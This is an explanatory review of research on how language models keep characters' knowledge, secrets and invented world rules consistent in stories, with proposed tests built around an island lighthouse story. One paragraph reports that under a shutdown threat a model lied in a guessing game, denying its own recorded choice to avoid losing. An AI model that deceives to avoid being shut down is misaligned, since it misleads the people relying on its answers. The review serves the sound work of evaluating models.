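Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the right behaviour is disputable. Someone who asks Marilyn Monroe about current politics may want to hear what she would think of it, and would find it dull to be reminded that she died in 1962. By that standard, the models that almost always answered did the right thing, apart from their mistakes. A test should therefore tell the model which rule applies. The right behaviour is less disputable for Tomas, because the story depends on what he doesn't know.

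### Facts a character has but hasn't stated

Suppose a visitor asks Ines to think of an object in the lighthouse, and she says she has one in mind. From then on, the story includes a specific object, although no sentence names it.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, use the game of twenty questions to argue that a model playing Ines wouldn't have chosen anything. It would produce each answer to fit the earlier ones, and the set of possible objects would shrink as the game went on. They point out that if a player gives up, asks for the object and then has the model generate that reply again, the model sometimes names a different object that fits all the answers equally well. Someone who had chosen an object would name the same one each time. They note that an easy solution is to have the model record its choice in a hidden monologue.

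In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) prove that the problem is unavoidable without such a record. Suppose the conversation so far is compatible with both a lantern and a rope, and the visitor asks whether the object gives light. Ines should say yes if she chose the lantern and no if she chose the rope. A model that has only the visible conversation gets the same input in both cases, so it has the same probability of saying yes in each and can't be reliably right in both.

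Researchers tested whether a model keeps to one secret by copying a conversation after four turns. In one copy, the model had to reveal its secret, and in each of the others it had to say whether a particular candidate was the secret. It passed if it confirmed the secret it had revealed and rejected the rest. Four open models passed between 2% and 26% of the time when they played hangman or a patient with a hidden illness. When models had a private memory that a fixed procedure updated every turn, the best result in hangman was 100%. But Qwen3 32B still passed at most 20% of the time when playing the patient, so having a place to write the secret isn't always enough.

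In a simpler test, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10. They then asked about one number in each fresh copy of the conversation. If a model really chooses a number and answers honestly, its probabilities of saying yes to each of the ten numbers must add up to 1:

*P*(yes to 1) + *P*(yes to 2) + … + *P*(yes to 10) = 1

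For many models the sum was 0, because they denied every number. A sum near the ideal of 1 can be a coincidence. One version of GPT-4o scored 1.09, but the same version scored 2.18 when choosing from three numbers and 0.08 when choosing from twenty.

Huang, Sun and colleagues also had GPT-4o think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with others, such as whether it was heavier than a cat. GPT-4o finished 13.5% of games without contradicting itself. They blame the lack of a fixed hidden object, but in a control where they named the object in the prompt at every step and supplied the correct rankings, GPT-4o still did so in only 27.5% of games. Most of its contradictions probably came from comparing objects badly.

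A recent test with a current product gave equally poor results. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) reports five games of Bulls-and-Cows hosted by ChatGPT Voice on 26 November 2026. The host thinks of a five-digit number with no repeated digits and, after each guess, says how many digits are in the right place and how many are right but misplaced. A program tracked which of the 27,216 possible numbers still fitted all the answers. In every game, ChatGPT said it had chosen a number, but by turn 7 at the latest no number fitted.

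In one game, ChatGPT's first six answers ruled out every number except 73685. When the program guessed 73685, ChatGPT replied that only two digits were in the right place. In four games, the number ChatGPT gave at the end contradicted most of its earlier answers, and in the fifth it said it had forgotten the number. Some of these errors could be mistakes in comparing digits, which a host that had actually chosen a number could also make.

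A host without a number can also avoid contradictions by giving only answers that leave at least one number possible. In simulations by Kocakir and Ugurdag, such a host was indistinguishable from an honest one, and players needed an average of 5.92 guesses against either. A dishonest host that always kept as many numbers open as possible raised the average to 8.37. Catching that host requires proof that the number was fixed at the start. Kocakir and Ugurdag propose storing the number outside the conversation, scoring guesses with ordinary code, and giving the player a scrambled fingerprint of the number that anyone can check afterwards.

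Having a model write down its choice makes a large difference even without these precautions. *Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026) made models write down their chosen object on every turn of a game of twenty questions, then copied the conversation and asked about a different candidate in each copy. Without threats, three models from 2024 and 2025 never denied all the candidates. When the prompt threatened to shut the model down if it lost, Qwen3-235B denied all of them in 42% of games. Its choice was still written in the conversation, so the denial was a lie rather than a lapse of memory.

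### Drift over long conversations

Characters can also forget facts they knew at the start. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) summarizes several explanations, including that the opening description may have less influence as the conversation grows and that models tend to give the responses users seem to want.

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, tested seven models playing eight well-known characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. A judge model rated how well each reply matched the character's background and style, and whether the model stayed in character. All three ratings fell as the conversations went on, and the models' answers to personality questionnaires moved closer to those they gave without a role. The conversations took up well under the full context window, so running out of context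 wasn't the reason. The decline was steeper when users asked for recipes and travel plans than when they interviewed the character about itself.

The strongest evidence on less familiar characters points the other way. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) turned 40 stories, half of them published in 2026, into simulated worlds in which six models played the characters. They interviewed separate copies of each character at five points so that the interviews couldn't affect the story. Average scores for knowledge, relationships, and traits and values were between 87 and 96 out of 100, and the median change over a story was zero. The studies used different models and questions, so they aren't directly comparable, but part of the difference is probably that a character who spends the whole session inside its own story is constantly reminded of who it is.

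Zhang, Xu and colleagues also checked whether a character stated facts that appeared only in another character's description. This is the right check for Tomas, but they ran it only at the first interview, before most leaks could have happened. They found that a character's interview score didn't predict how much its description influenced its choices, so Tomas could tell an interviewer that his mother is dead and then write to her in the next scene.

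*PICon* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) makes interviews harder by basing each question on the previous answers and repeating the opening questions after 40 turns. None of the eight groups of simulated people it tested matched 63 real people overall. The study deliberately excluded fictional characters, and part of its score rewards agreement with the real world, but chained and repeated questions would work just as well on the island.

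### A test for Tomas

The test needs questions Tomas should be able to answer as well as ones he shouldn't. Otherwise, a model could pass by making him ignorant of everything. Here are some questions for day 6 of the story.

| Question | What it tests | Acceptable response |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the key to the lamp room? | An event he didn't witness | Ines has it |
| What will Ines tell the visitor on day 12? | The future | He doesn't know |
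| Who taught Beth Harmon chess? | Another universe | He has never heard of her |
| Will you write to your mother this winter? | A false belief | No, because she is dead |
| When does the next boat come? | Something he does know | Day 10 |

1. **Prepare three versions of the story.** In the first, the prompt says that the mother is alive but that Tomas doesn't know it. The second leaves out that she is alive. In the third, Ines tells him on day 9. If he writes to his mother only in the first version, the fact has probably leaked from the prompt. If he also does so in the second, the model has lost track of what he believes. In the third version he should stop calling her dead from day 9 on, and a model that merely avoids the subject will fail.
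2. **Test words and actions separately.** In one copy of the conversation, ask Tomas whether his mother is alive. In another, have the boatman offer to carry letters to the mainland and see what Tomas does. Let the model reply freely, and record whether he declines, whether he reveals anything and whether his other facts are right.
3. **Repeat after 10, 50 and 100 turns.** Run some sessions entirely within the story and others with unrelated requests mixed in. Always test on copies, because a question about the mother would remind the model of what Tomas believes.
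4. **Give him a secret.** Have Tomas hide his mother's photograph in one of five places without saying where. Then ask about each place in a separate copy, and ask him to reveal the place in a sixth. He should say yes to exactly one, and it should be the one he reveals. Compare sessions in which the fact ledger stores the hiding place privately with sessions in which nothing does.
5. **Run enough sessions.** If Tomas never writes to his mother in 20 independent sessions, the true rate could still be as high as 14%. With 100 sessions and no letter, it is probably below 3%.

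## Testing premises that contradict the real world

A model playing Tomas has to ignore something in its prompt, while a model writing about the island has to ignore something it learned in training, that iron sinks. This makes "iron floats" a better test than "Ines carries a brass key". The model can get the key right by copying an earlier sentence, because nothing in its training text suggests who carries it. But the model has read about sinking iron many times, and the story may mention floating iron only once. Errors about iron are also easier to interpret, because a model that loses track of the rule will probably sink the anchor, whereas one that loses track of the key could put it anywhere.

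### A pair of matched stories

A fair test needs two versions of the story that differ in one sentence. For example, the sentence could say that iron floats in one version and that it sinks in the other. The text between that sentence and the questions should not show how iron behaves in water, because a detail such as a floating anchor would repeat the rule.

| Question | What it tests | If iron floats | If iron sinks |
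|---|---|---|---|
| Does iron float or sink here? | Direct recall | It floats | It sinks |
| The iron anchor slips off the jetty. What happens to it? | A one-step consequence | It stays on the surface | It goes to the bottom |
| How do ships moor off the island? | A consequence several steps away | Any way that doesn't need iron to sink | With an iron anchor, for example |
| The brass key falls off the jetty. What happens to it? | Whether the rule spreads too far | It sinks | It sinks |

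The evaluator asks each question soon after the story states the rule and again much later, say after 20,000 words. As in the test for Tomas, the evaluator asks each question in a separate copy of the story. The model should answer in its own words where possible, since a model that guesses between "float" and "sink" will be right half the time.

A third version about a made-up metal is also useful. If the premise is "orrel floats", stored knowledge about iron neither helps nor hinders the model. A model that keeps orrel afloat but lets iron sink is falling back on its training, while one that fails equally with both is probably failing to retain the rule or work out its consequences.

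A story can also show its rule without stating it. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes a world in which force sets an object's speed rather than its acceleration (F = mv), so a steady push produces a steady speed. The models read 12 eyewitness observations and had to work out the rules themselves. In the lighthouse example, the equivalent would be a scene where an anchor bobs in the harbour without explanation. This test is harder, but its failures are ambiguous because a reader could reasonably decide that the anchor is hollow. It is better to start with the stated rule and try the unstated version later.

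### Computing the reversion rate

The reversion rate is the share of questions on which a model gives the real-world answer although the story requires a different one. It should include only questions that the model can handle under the ordinary rule. A pair of questions is therefore usable if the model's answer in the ordinary story is right there and would be wrong in the invented one. "With an iron anchor" makes a usable pair, but "by tying up to the jetty" doesn't, because it works in both worlds. If *n* pairs are usable, and in *r* of them the model gives the real-world answer in the invented story, then

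reversion rate = *r* / *n*

As in CHARM's override check, other wrong answers don't count. The table illustrates the calculation with made-up numbers, starting from 100 pairs in each row.

| Question | Words since the rule | Usable pairs | Followed the rule | Real-world answer | Other error | Reversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | 100 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 0 | 1% |
| Direct recall | 20,000 | 100 | 95 | 4 | 1 | 4% |
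| One step | 100 | 98 | 90 | 7 | 1 | 7% |
| One step | 20,000 | 96 | 72 | 20 | 4 | 21% |
| Several steps | 100 | 60 | 36 | 18 | 6 | 30% |
| Several steps | 20,000 | 60 | 24 | 30 | 6 | 50% |

After 20,000 words, this imaginary model still states the rule correctly 95% of the time, but it writes that the anchor sinks in 21% of the usable pairs. Forgetting can explain only a small share of these errors. Mostly the model can state the rule but doesn't apply it, so a reminder just before the scene might help. If direct recall had fallen as far as the one-step answers, forgetting would be the main problem.

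A model could get a perfect reversion rate by making everything float. The evaluator should also report how often the model applies the invented rule where it doesn't hold, as in the question about the brass key.

### Combining a premise with stored knowledge

In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) tested one-step and two-step consequences without a story. They told a model to assume that one event causes another, then asked a yes-or-no question about cause and effect. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-4o and the reasoning model GPT-5 (Thinking) before any extra training. Guessing would score 50%.

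| The premise | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with stored knowledge | Heavy rain causes flooding. Does it damage infrastructure? | 90% to 100% |
| Adds something new | Heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does it improve his health? | 60% to 75% |
| Contradicts stored knowledge | Heavy rain makes deserts expand. Does it help cacti grow? | About 50% |
| Is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does heavy rain cause flooding? | High, and nearly perfect for GPT-5 |

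Yamin and colleagues conclude that models often fall back entirely on stored knowledge, but an accuracy of 50% doesn't quite show that. A model that always fell back would miss every question where the premise changes the answer. The researchers observe that the answers instead went back and forth between the premise and stored knowledge. Some of the questions are also debatable, since a person could accept that heavy rain makes deserts expand and still think it rots cacti. Matched questions with open-ended answers would show how many of the errors came from falling back on stored knowledge.

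Fine-tuning (further training) on 160 examples with worked reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy to about 90% when the premise added something new, but hardly helped when the premise contradicted the model's stored knowledge. Fine-tuning also made a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, worse at ignoring irrelevant premises.

To find out why, Yamin and colleagues trained small models from scratch on an artificial network of facts, then fine-tuned them on three kinds of question. One kind resembles "If Paris were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" Another has an irrelevant premise, such as New York being in Canada when the question is about the Eiffel Tower. The models soon learned to answer with whatever the premise named, which is right for the first kind but wrong for the second. They never did well on irrelevant premises, although these made up a third of the fine-tuning examples.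 In the island example, a model with this habit would say that the brass key floats as well as the anchor.

Fine-tuning the small models on a task without conflict worked perfectly, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the damage. Mixing the counterfactual questions into the original training also worked, with accuracy close to 100% even on the hardest questions. The trouble seems to come from teaching the skill late and from few examples, at least in models this small. Large commercial models showed the opposite bias, towards stored knowledge. Yamin and colleagues suggest that companies' training for factual accuracy causes this bias, which is plausible, but they didn't test the explanation on those models.

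### Altered documents and newer models

Studies from 2026 still find that models do worse when a text departs from what they know, but the losses are much smaller than a fall to 50%. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, replaced the names, dates and numbers in the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles with invented ones, keeping the logic intact. Nine models answered 12 questions about each original and about ten invented variants of it. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the replacements, every model did worse, by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. Across all questions, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%.

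More reasoning didn't narrow the gap. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with adjustable reasoning effort, the gap was 3.1 points at low effort and about 4.4 at medium and high effort.

When the models failed a reasoning question about an invented document, they reverted to the real-world answer, the one in the original article, only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time. This finding probably doesn't carry over to the lighthouse, because floating iron is still called iron, and the word can remind a model of the real metal. A model reading about an invented space programme has little reason to think of Apollo, so these documents are more like the story about orrel.

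Tighidet and colleagues also tested documents in which they replaced only some of the details. These are closer to the lighthouse story because familiar names appear next to false claims about them. Accuracy fell as the share of replaced details rose towards 50%, then partly recovered as it approached 100%, so a half-altered document seems harder than a wholly invented one. The share of real-world answers in these mixed documents would be a better guide to what happens to the anchor.

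Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026), in *CRiT-QA*, kept the original questions and rewrote the supporting paragraphs so that the chain of facts led to a fictional answer. They told the models to answer using only the paragraphs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers exactly matched the expected ones 59% of the time with the original paragraphs and 51% with the rewritten ones. For the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 35% and 25%.

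These drops may have occurred because stored knowledge interfered with the rewritten text, or because it helped with the original text by letting a model answer correctly even when it had misread a paragraph. Comparing only two versions can't separate these causes, which is the main reason to include orrel. The difference between the sinking-iron and orrel versions measures the help, and the difference between the orrel and floating-iron versions measures the interference.

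When Yun and colleagues also added misleading paragraphs, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 23% on two-step questions to 13% on four-step questions. Consequences may be harder to work out when they are more steps away from the premise, but the questions with more steps also came with more misleading paragraphs.

The wording of a rule can matter as much as its content. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Code over Words*, used *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which players rewrite the laws of the world by pushing words around, for example to make lava safe. In 45 scenarios, they took the probability a model gave to the word that fitted the current rules and subtracted the probability of the word that fitted ordinary expectations:

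Δ*P* = *P*(word that fits the rules) − *P*(word that fits ordinary expectations)

With the rules in plain English, Llama-3-70B scored −0.18, meaning it favoured the ordinary meaning, and more strongly than the 8B version did. With the rules written as program code, it scored +0.29. A ledger could therefore store the island's rule both in English and as `floats["iron"] = True`. But the models are from 2024 and had to respond without reasoning first, and the code may just have made the right word easier to copy.

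### The peanut in love

People adapt to impossible premises within a few sentences. Nieuwland and Van Berkum (2006), in *When Peanuts Fall in Love*, measured this with the N400, an electrical brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word. The response is larger when the word is harder to fit into its context.

In their first experiment, Dutch students listened to stories about a sailor who consults a psychotherapist. In half of the stories, an object replaced the person, so the therapist consoled a yacht. The object produced a larger N400 than the person in the first sentence, but there was no significant difference in the third or fifth. In the third sentence, the verb just before the object ("consoled") still caused a slightly larger response than in the ordinary story, so the adaptation wasn't quite complete. That difference had also disappeared by the fifth.

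The second experiment had 42 students. In one story, a peanut dances, smiles and sings about a girl he has just met. After that, hearing that the peanut was "salted" produced a larger N400 than hearing that he was "in love", so the impossible event had become easier to process than the normal one. Nearly all of the students said they pictured the objects as cartoon characters, and the researchers suspect that the cartoon genre explains much of the effect.

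This is a useful benchmark for how quickly people accept a premise, but not for how long they keep to it. The peanut behaves like a person in every sentence, whereas the rule in the lighthouse story may come up once and then not again for 20,000 words. Also, "salted" is an odd detail to bring up but doesn't contradict the story, since a peanut in love could be salted.

Two groups repeated the experiments on language models using surprisal, which is high when a model gives a word a low probability:

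surprisal = −log₂ *P*(word | preceding text)

Surprisal measures how improbable a word is in its context. A word with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3 bits. *Can Peanuts Fall in Love with Distributional Semantics?* (Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen, 2023) tested six models on the original Dutch stories. Without the story, "salted" had a lower surprisal than "in love" in all six models. With the story, the difference disappeared in four models and reversed in the other two, both Dutch versions of GPT-2.

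They then tried word vectors, which are much simpler than a language model. Each vector is a list of numbers that represents a word based on the words that tend to appear near it. Averaging the vectors over a story discards the word order and who did what. Yet in two of the three sets of vectors, the story's average was closer to "in love" than to "salted". Words such as "singing" and "crazy about" are enough to make "in love" likely, so a model could pass this test without representing the peanut as alive.

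*When Language Models Fall in Love* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2023) repeated the experiments in English with ten models of up to 30 billion parameters. The models adapted too, though only the largest matched people by the third mention of the object. The researchers acknowledge that the models could have been copying or relying on shallow cues, so they also wrote 10,000 sentence openings with just one hint that an object was alive. One model's most likely next word was "walk" after "The kilt commented and started to", but "ring" after "The telephone sighed and began to", a reversion to what real telephones do.

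Other studies give more reasons to be careful with probabilities. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) found that models often assign a higher probability to an impossible sentence than to a merely unusual one if the impossible sentence uses words related to the context. In one comparison, every model did so at least half the time. *Shades of Zero* (2025) points out that training text is full of fiction and figures of speech, so the probability of a sentence also depends on how often people write such things without meaning them literally.

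*Unpredictable But Expected* (2026) tested newer models with contexts that could make an implausible sentence acceptable. An unrealistic scenario raised the sentence's probability less often than an unusual protagonist did. If the same is true of longer stories, models may adapt more readily to one enchanted anchor than to a sea in which all iron floats.

A small change to the lighthouse story would rule out simple word association. One version says that iron floats and brass sinks, and the other says that brass floats and iron sinks. Both contain exactly the same words, so their averaged word vectors are identical. If a model gives "floated" a higher probability after "The iron anchor fell into the water and" in the first version than in the second, it must have used the story's statement of which metal floats.

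### How far an invented rule reaches

Under the principle of minimal departure, readers change only what the text requires, but they can disagree about what that is. One reader of the lighthouse story keeps everything about iron the same except that it floats, so it is as heavy as ever. Another keeps the rule that things float when they are less dense than water, so iron must be light, and an iron hammer would be poor at driving nails. Both readers have made a small change to the real world, and nothing in the story favours either reading.

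The Eiffel Tower question has the same problem. The tower now stands in Italy if the border moved yesterday, but perhaps nobody would have built it if Paris had always been Italian. Yamin and colleagues' answer key assumes that the border moved, which is reasonable in a test of two-step reasoning but would be too strict for judging a novel.

*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 220 open questions about counterfactual premises, some drawn from a forum where writers discuss invented worlds. One is what would have happened if smartphones had never become widespread. The questions have no single correct answer, so a judge model checks whether the links in the explanation hold and whether it stays faithful to the premise. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1.

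Among answers that scored below 60, between 14.5% (GPT-5.5) and 38.8% (Qwen3-Max and Gemini 3.1 Pro) drifted away from the premise, while 49% to 70% had missing or unsupported causal links. So when working out remote consequences, a model is more likely to skip a step than to abandon the rule, which is a good reason to count reversions separately from other errors.

People can agree on how good an answer is even when they would have given different answers themselves. In a check of the judge, human raters' overall scores correlated with one another at 0.94. But good questions are hard to write, and Wang, Du and colleagues rejected 64% of their 611 candidate questions. For the lighthouse, the solution is to decide in advance which consequences to score and how to score them.

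| Claim in the story | Does it follow from "iron floats"? | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| A dropped iron anchor stays on the surface | Yes | Right or wrong |
| A brass key sinks | Yes, because the rule doesn't mention brass | Right or wrong |
| Ships moor with stone anchors | It is one of several possibilities | Accept anything that doesn't need iron to sink |
| Iron hammers are light | Careful readers disagree | Don't score it |
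| Steel floats | Careful readers disagree | Don't score it |

Several people can sort the claims by reading the story and judging each claim independently. If they agree that a claim is impossible on the island, a model that makes it has broken the premise. If they disagree, either answer is acceptable until the story establishes one. For example, once Ines complains about the weight of her iron hammer, it is also a premise that iron is heavy.

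## What the tests show about a model's internal record of the story

If a model keeps Ines's key on the sea floor for fifty turns, it seems to have a record of where the key is. Researchers often call such a record a world model, though they disagree about what the term means. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) distinguishes two main uses of the term: a representation that helps a system understand its present situation, and a system that predicts what will happen next. For stories, a useful definition is an internal representation of a situation that the model updates as the situation changes and uses to determine what it writes.

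### Three claims about the record

This definition combines three claims that need different evidence. Researchers test them by examining a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. The model turns each token into a long list of these numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, which adjust the numbers based on the earlier tokens. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read information from the activations, such as who has the key.

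| Claim | Evidence it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the story can be read from the activations | A probe finds them in new stories, and does better than the same probe given only the words | A probe can tell where the key is |
| The model updates a record as it reads | Probes find the current state of everything after each event, before anyone asks about it | After the splash, the key's location changes from "Ines" to "sea floor" and nothing else changes |
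| The record drives the output | Editing the record changes what the model writes in the matching way | If researchers change "sea floor" back to "Ines", she unlocks the door |

A model's activations can contain a fact that the model never uses. A model can also use a fact without keeping a running record, by retrieving it from the earlier text when it becomes relevant.

Even the first claim is hard to establish, because an elaborate probe can compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the model. Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, used simple generated stories in which, for example, Mary picks up a football and walks to another room. The football moves with her, although the sentence about her walk doesn't mention it. A linear probe, the simplest kind, read an object's location from Qwen2.5-7B's activations correctly 42% of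 the time. A more elaborate decoder was right 98.1% of the time, but it carried its estimates forward from sentence to sentence and had a built-in rule that a held object is wherever its holder is.

Liu then replaced the activations with the raw word vectors of the current sentence, which the model hadn't processed yet. The same decoder was right 98.5% of the time. Evidently the decoder itself was doing the tracking, so its success doesn't show that Qwen was doing it.

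### The box task

Older models had trouble with the more basic task of tracking which things exist in the story. Schuster and Linzen (2022), in *When a sentence does not introduce a discourse entity*, tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 on sentences such as one saying that John owns a dog but not a cat. After that sentence, a continuation about "the dog" should be more likely than one about "the cat". The models didn't systematically show the right preference when a sentence mentioned two things like this.

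Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, tested whether models can follow changes. Their prompts describe the contents of seven boxes and then list up to 12 operations. Here is a shortened example with objects from the lighthouse:

> The key is in Box 0, the lantern is in Box 1, the rope and the map are in Box 2. Put the compass into Box 1. Remove the map from Box 2. Move the key from Box 0 to Box 1. Box 1 contains the …

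The right answer is the lantern, the compass and the key, in any order. If no operation affects a box, a model can copy the answer from the initial description, so *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) counts these trivial cases separately.

Of the existing models that Kim and Schuster first tried, only the GPT-3.5 models, which had trained on large amounts of code, could do the task. The researchers concluded that models can learn to track objects but that training on ordinary text alone doesn't bring out this ability.

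A correct answer doesn't show how the model found it. The model could have updated a list of all seven boxes after each operation, or it could have waited for the question and then looked for everything relevant to Box 1.

### Looking for a running record

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, tried to find out which of these happens. They studied CodeLlama-13B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-70B, which date from 2023 and 2024, and did most of the work on CodeLlama. They trained three sets of linear probes on the activations at the last word before the answer, the "the" in "Box 1 contains the":

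- **Global probes** predict which of the seven boxes an object is in, or that it is in none.
- **Local probes** predict whether an object is in the box that the question is about.
- **Mention probes** predict whether the text has mentioned an object at all.

If CodeLlama had kept a list of all the boxes, the global probes should have worked. But their accuracy on objects the text had mentioned stayed below 0.3, where guessing would give about 0.12. The local probes reached nearly 0.9, where guessing would give 0.5. The mention probes also did well, so the activations contained information about which objects had come up, but that information was not sorted by box. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern. Tang and colleagues conclude that these models gather the relevant facts when the question comes and keep no running record of the whole scene.

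The local probes' accuracy of 90% is only slightly better than the roughly 86% a probe would get by always answering "not in this box", since an object can be in only one of the seven boxes. The local probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box (recall), and 57% of the objects they placed there were correct (precision). Tang and colleagues also trained probes on the box numbers inside the operations, to see whether the model updates each box as it reads. These probes were almost as accurate, at 88%, but their recall was only 29% and their precision 13%. These differences in recall and precision support the conclusion better than the accuracies do.

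Once the models know the question, they seem to combine all the relevant operations at once. Tang and colleagues also tested whether the models work through the changes in order, with the box's original contents in the early layers and the updated contents in later ones. They found that the earlier contents were no easier to read in the early layers.

A linear probe at one word could miss a record that the model spreads over many words or stores in a more complicated form. The probes on the operations make this less likely but don't rule it out.

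The other reason is that CodeLlama was bad at the task. Without worked examples in the prompt, it gave the exact contents of a non-empty box in only 13% of cases after one change to that box, and in at most 29% after any number of changes. A model that usually loses track of the contents is a poor choice for finding a good record of them. However, it often got part of the answer right, and several of the experiments used only those cases. Llama-3.1-70B was right 91% of the time after one change if the prompt included two worked examples, but the researchers probed it without the examples, when its accuracy was 29%.

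### The removal tag

When an object is added to a box, the models link it to the box's number, much as they do with objects in the initial description. Removal works differently. When the text included "Remove the jar from Box 2", the jar became a less likely answer relative to the other objects, even if the question was about another box.

Tang and colleagues found a signal at the word "jar" that marks the jar as removed, which they call a remove tag. When they erased the tag from the activations at that word, the model often named the jar as if it were still in the box. Erasing the corresponding signal at the box number had no such effect. The tag that the model uses is therefore tied to the jar but not to Box 2, so it makes the model less likely to name a jar as the contents of any box.

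This shortcut does no harm in the original task, because no two objects there have the same name. Tang and colleagues predicted three situations where the shortcut would fail and wrote 300 examples of each. In the table, "missing" is the share of cases where the model wrongly treated the object as gone, and "repaired" is the share of those failures that erasing the tag fixed.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B, missing | Repaired | Llama-3.1-70B, missing | Repaired |
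|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the text says to remove it from Box 0 | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Box 0 and Box 3 each hold a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| The text removes the peach from Box 1 and then puts it in Box 0 | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

The two-pill case is the clearest. In the hat case, a reader might reasonably decide that the speaker named the wrong box and that the hat is gone. Erasing the tag helped CodeLlama least in the peach case, probably because the model also has to work out which operation came last. Llama's 50% is based on only a handful of failures.

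The same shortcut would cause recognizable errors in a story. If a visitor drops her own brass key into the sea, the model might write as if Ines had lost hers. If a diver brings Ines's key back, the model might still describe the room as locked. Both cases would be useful as planted errors for testing a detector and as scenes for testing a writer, since a general benchmark might contain few of either.

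The tag also shows why the three claims need separate tests, since it drives the output but isn't part of an up-to-date record of the scene.

### Evidence for richer records

The best evidence for a world model comes from the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a GPT-style model on sequences of moves, without ever showing it the board, and found that probes could read the state of the board from its activations. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, review this work and note that the internal board supports predictions even for positions that no game can reach. Researchers can create such positions only by editing the activations, so these predictions are evidence that the model uses its internal record to produce its output.

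Other models do well without such a record. Drożdż and Heilbron describe one that learned to predict routes through a city almost perfectly, although its internal map made no spatial sense. Models trained on the paths of planets failed to recover Newton's laws.

Othello also differs from a story in ways that favour a running record. The board always has the same 64 squares, the rules never change, and the legal moves depend on the positions of many discs. A model writing a novel can usually predict the next word without a record of where every object is.

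The early evidence from texts was weaker than it first seemed. In 2021, Belinda Li and colleagues reported that probes could read the states of things from a model's activations, for example that a box holding only a key is empty once someone takes the key out. According to Drożdż and Heilbron, later work by Kim and Schuster showed that most of the reported accuracy came from trivial cases that required no tracking.

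In 2025, Belinda Li, Zifan Carl Guo and Jacob Andreas found that small models trained to follow rearrangements, much like tracking a ball under shuffled cups, learn to combine the changes step by step from layer to layer. Tang and colleagues suspect that their own models didn't do this because the box task names every object it moves. A model can search for the word "key" in "move the key", but "swap the first and third cups" doesn't mention the ball. A story can move a key by naming it ("Ines dropped the key") or without naming it ("she emptied her pockets into the sea").

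A model that reasons in writing before it answers can also write a note such as "the key is on the sea floor, so the lamp room stays locked" and update it after each event. Tang and colleagues cite theoretical work finding that written reasoning eases the limits that a fixed number of layers places on tracking. They suggest it may also help because the signal that links a removal to a particular box fades as more operations follow, and written reasoning divides the problem into shorter stretches.

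Such notes are a running record kept in the text. A current reasoning model may therefore not need a record in its activations, and the CodeLlama results don't show that it lacks one altogether. To check that the story depends on the notes, researchers could change "sea floor" to "pocket" in the reasoning and see whether Ines opens the door.

### Short stories in ordinary prose

The box task is more like a puzzle than a story. Drożdż and Heilbron instead wrote short scenes in which someone tidies her room and moves up to four objects between containers such as a bag, a box and a drawer. They tested 48 people on all but the hardest scenes. When people had to type the object's final location, their accuracy fell from 87% with one object in one place to 65% with three objects. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were nearly perfect at every level of difficulty.

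Much smaller models could also track where objects were. Pythia models with at least 410 million parameters did about as well as people when the researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to a correct and an incorrect continuation. The smallest of these models is less than a thirtieth of the size of CodeLlama-13B. Replacing the objects with made-up words or absurd things, such as a volcano in a drawer, changed accuracy by no more than three percentage points, so the models weren't just guessing from where objects are usually kept.

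The comparison with people isn't quite fair, because people had 40 seconds to read the scene and apparently answered from memory, while a model can draw on the whole text as it answers. Also, in the sample scenes, the answer is always the last container named in the last sentence that mentions the object, so a model could copy it from there without tracking anything. Drożdż and Heilbron acknowledge that outputs alone can't show which method a model uses. One extra sentence would keep this copying method from working. For example, the character could carry the drawer up to the attic, and the question could be which room the key was in.

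### Noticing a contradiction without reporting it

A model may detect internally that a sentence conflicts with the story without reporting it. de Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025), in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, tested this with 25 pairs of short stories. Psychologists wrote 18 pairs for experiments on reading, and the researchers added seven with help from Claude. The stories in each pair are almost identical, but they differ in an earlier passage, so the same later sentence fits one story and conflicts with the other. In one conflicting version, Mary, a vegetarian, orders a cheeseburger, and in another, Tim puts on old faded jeans to go to a formal restaurant.

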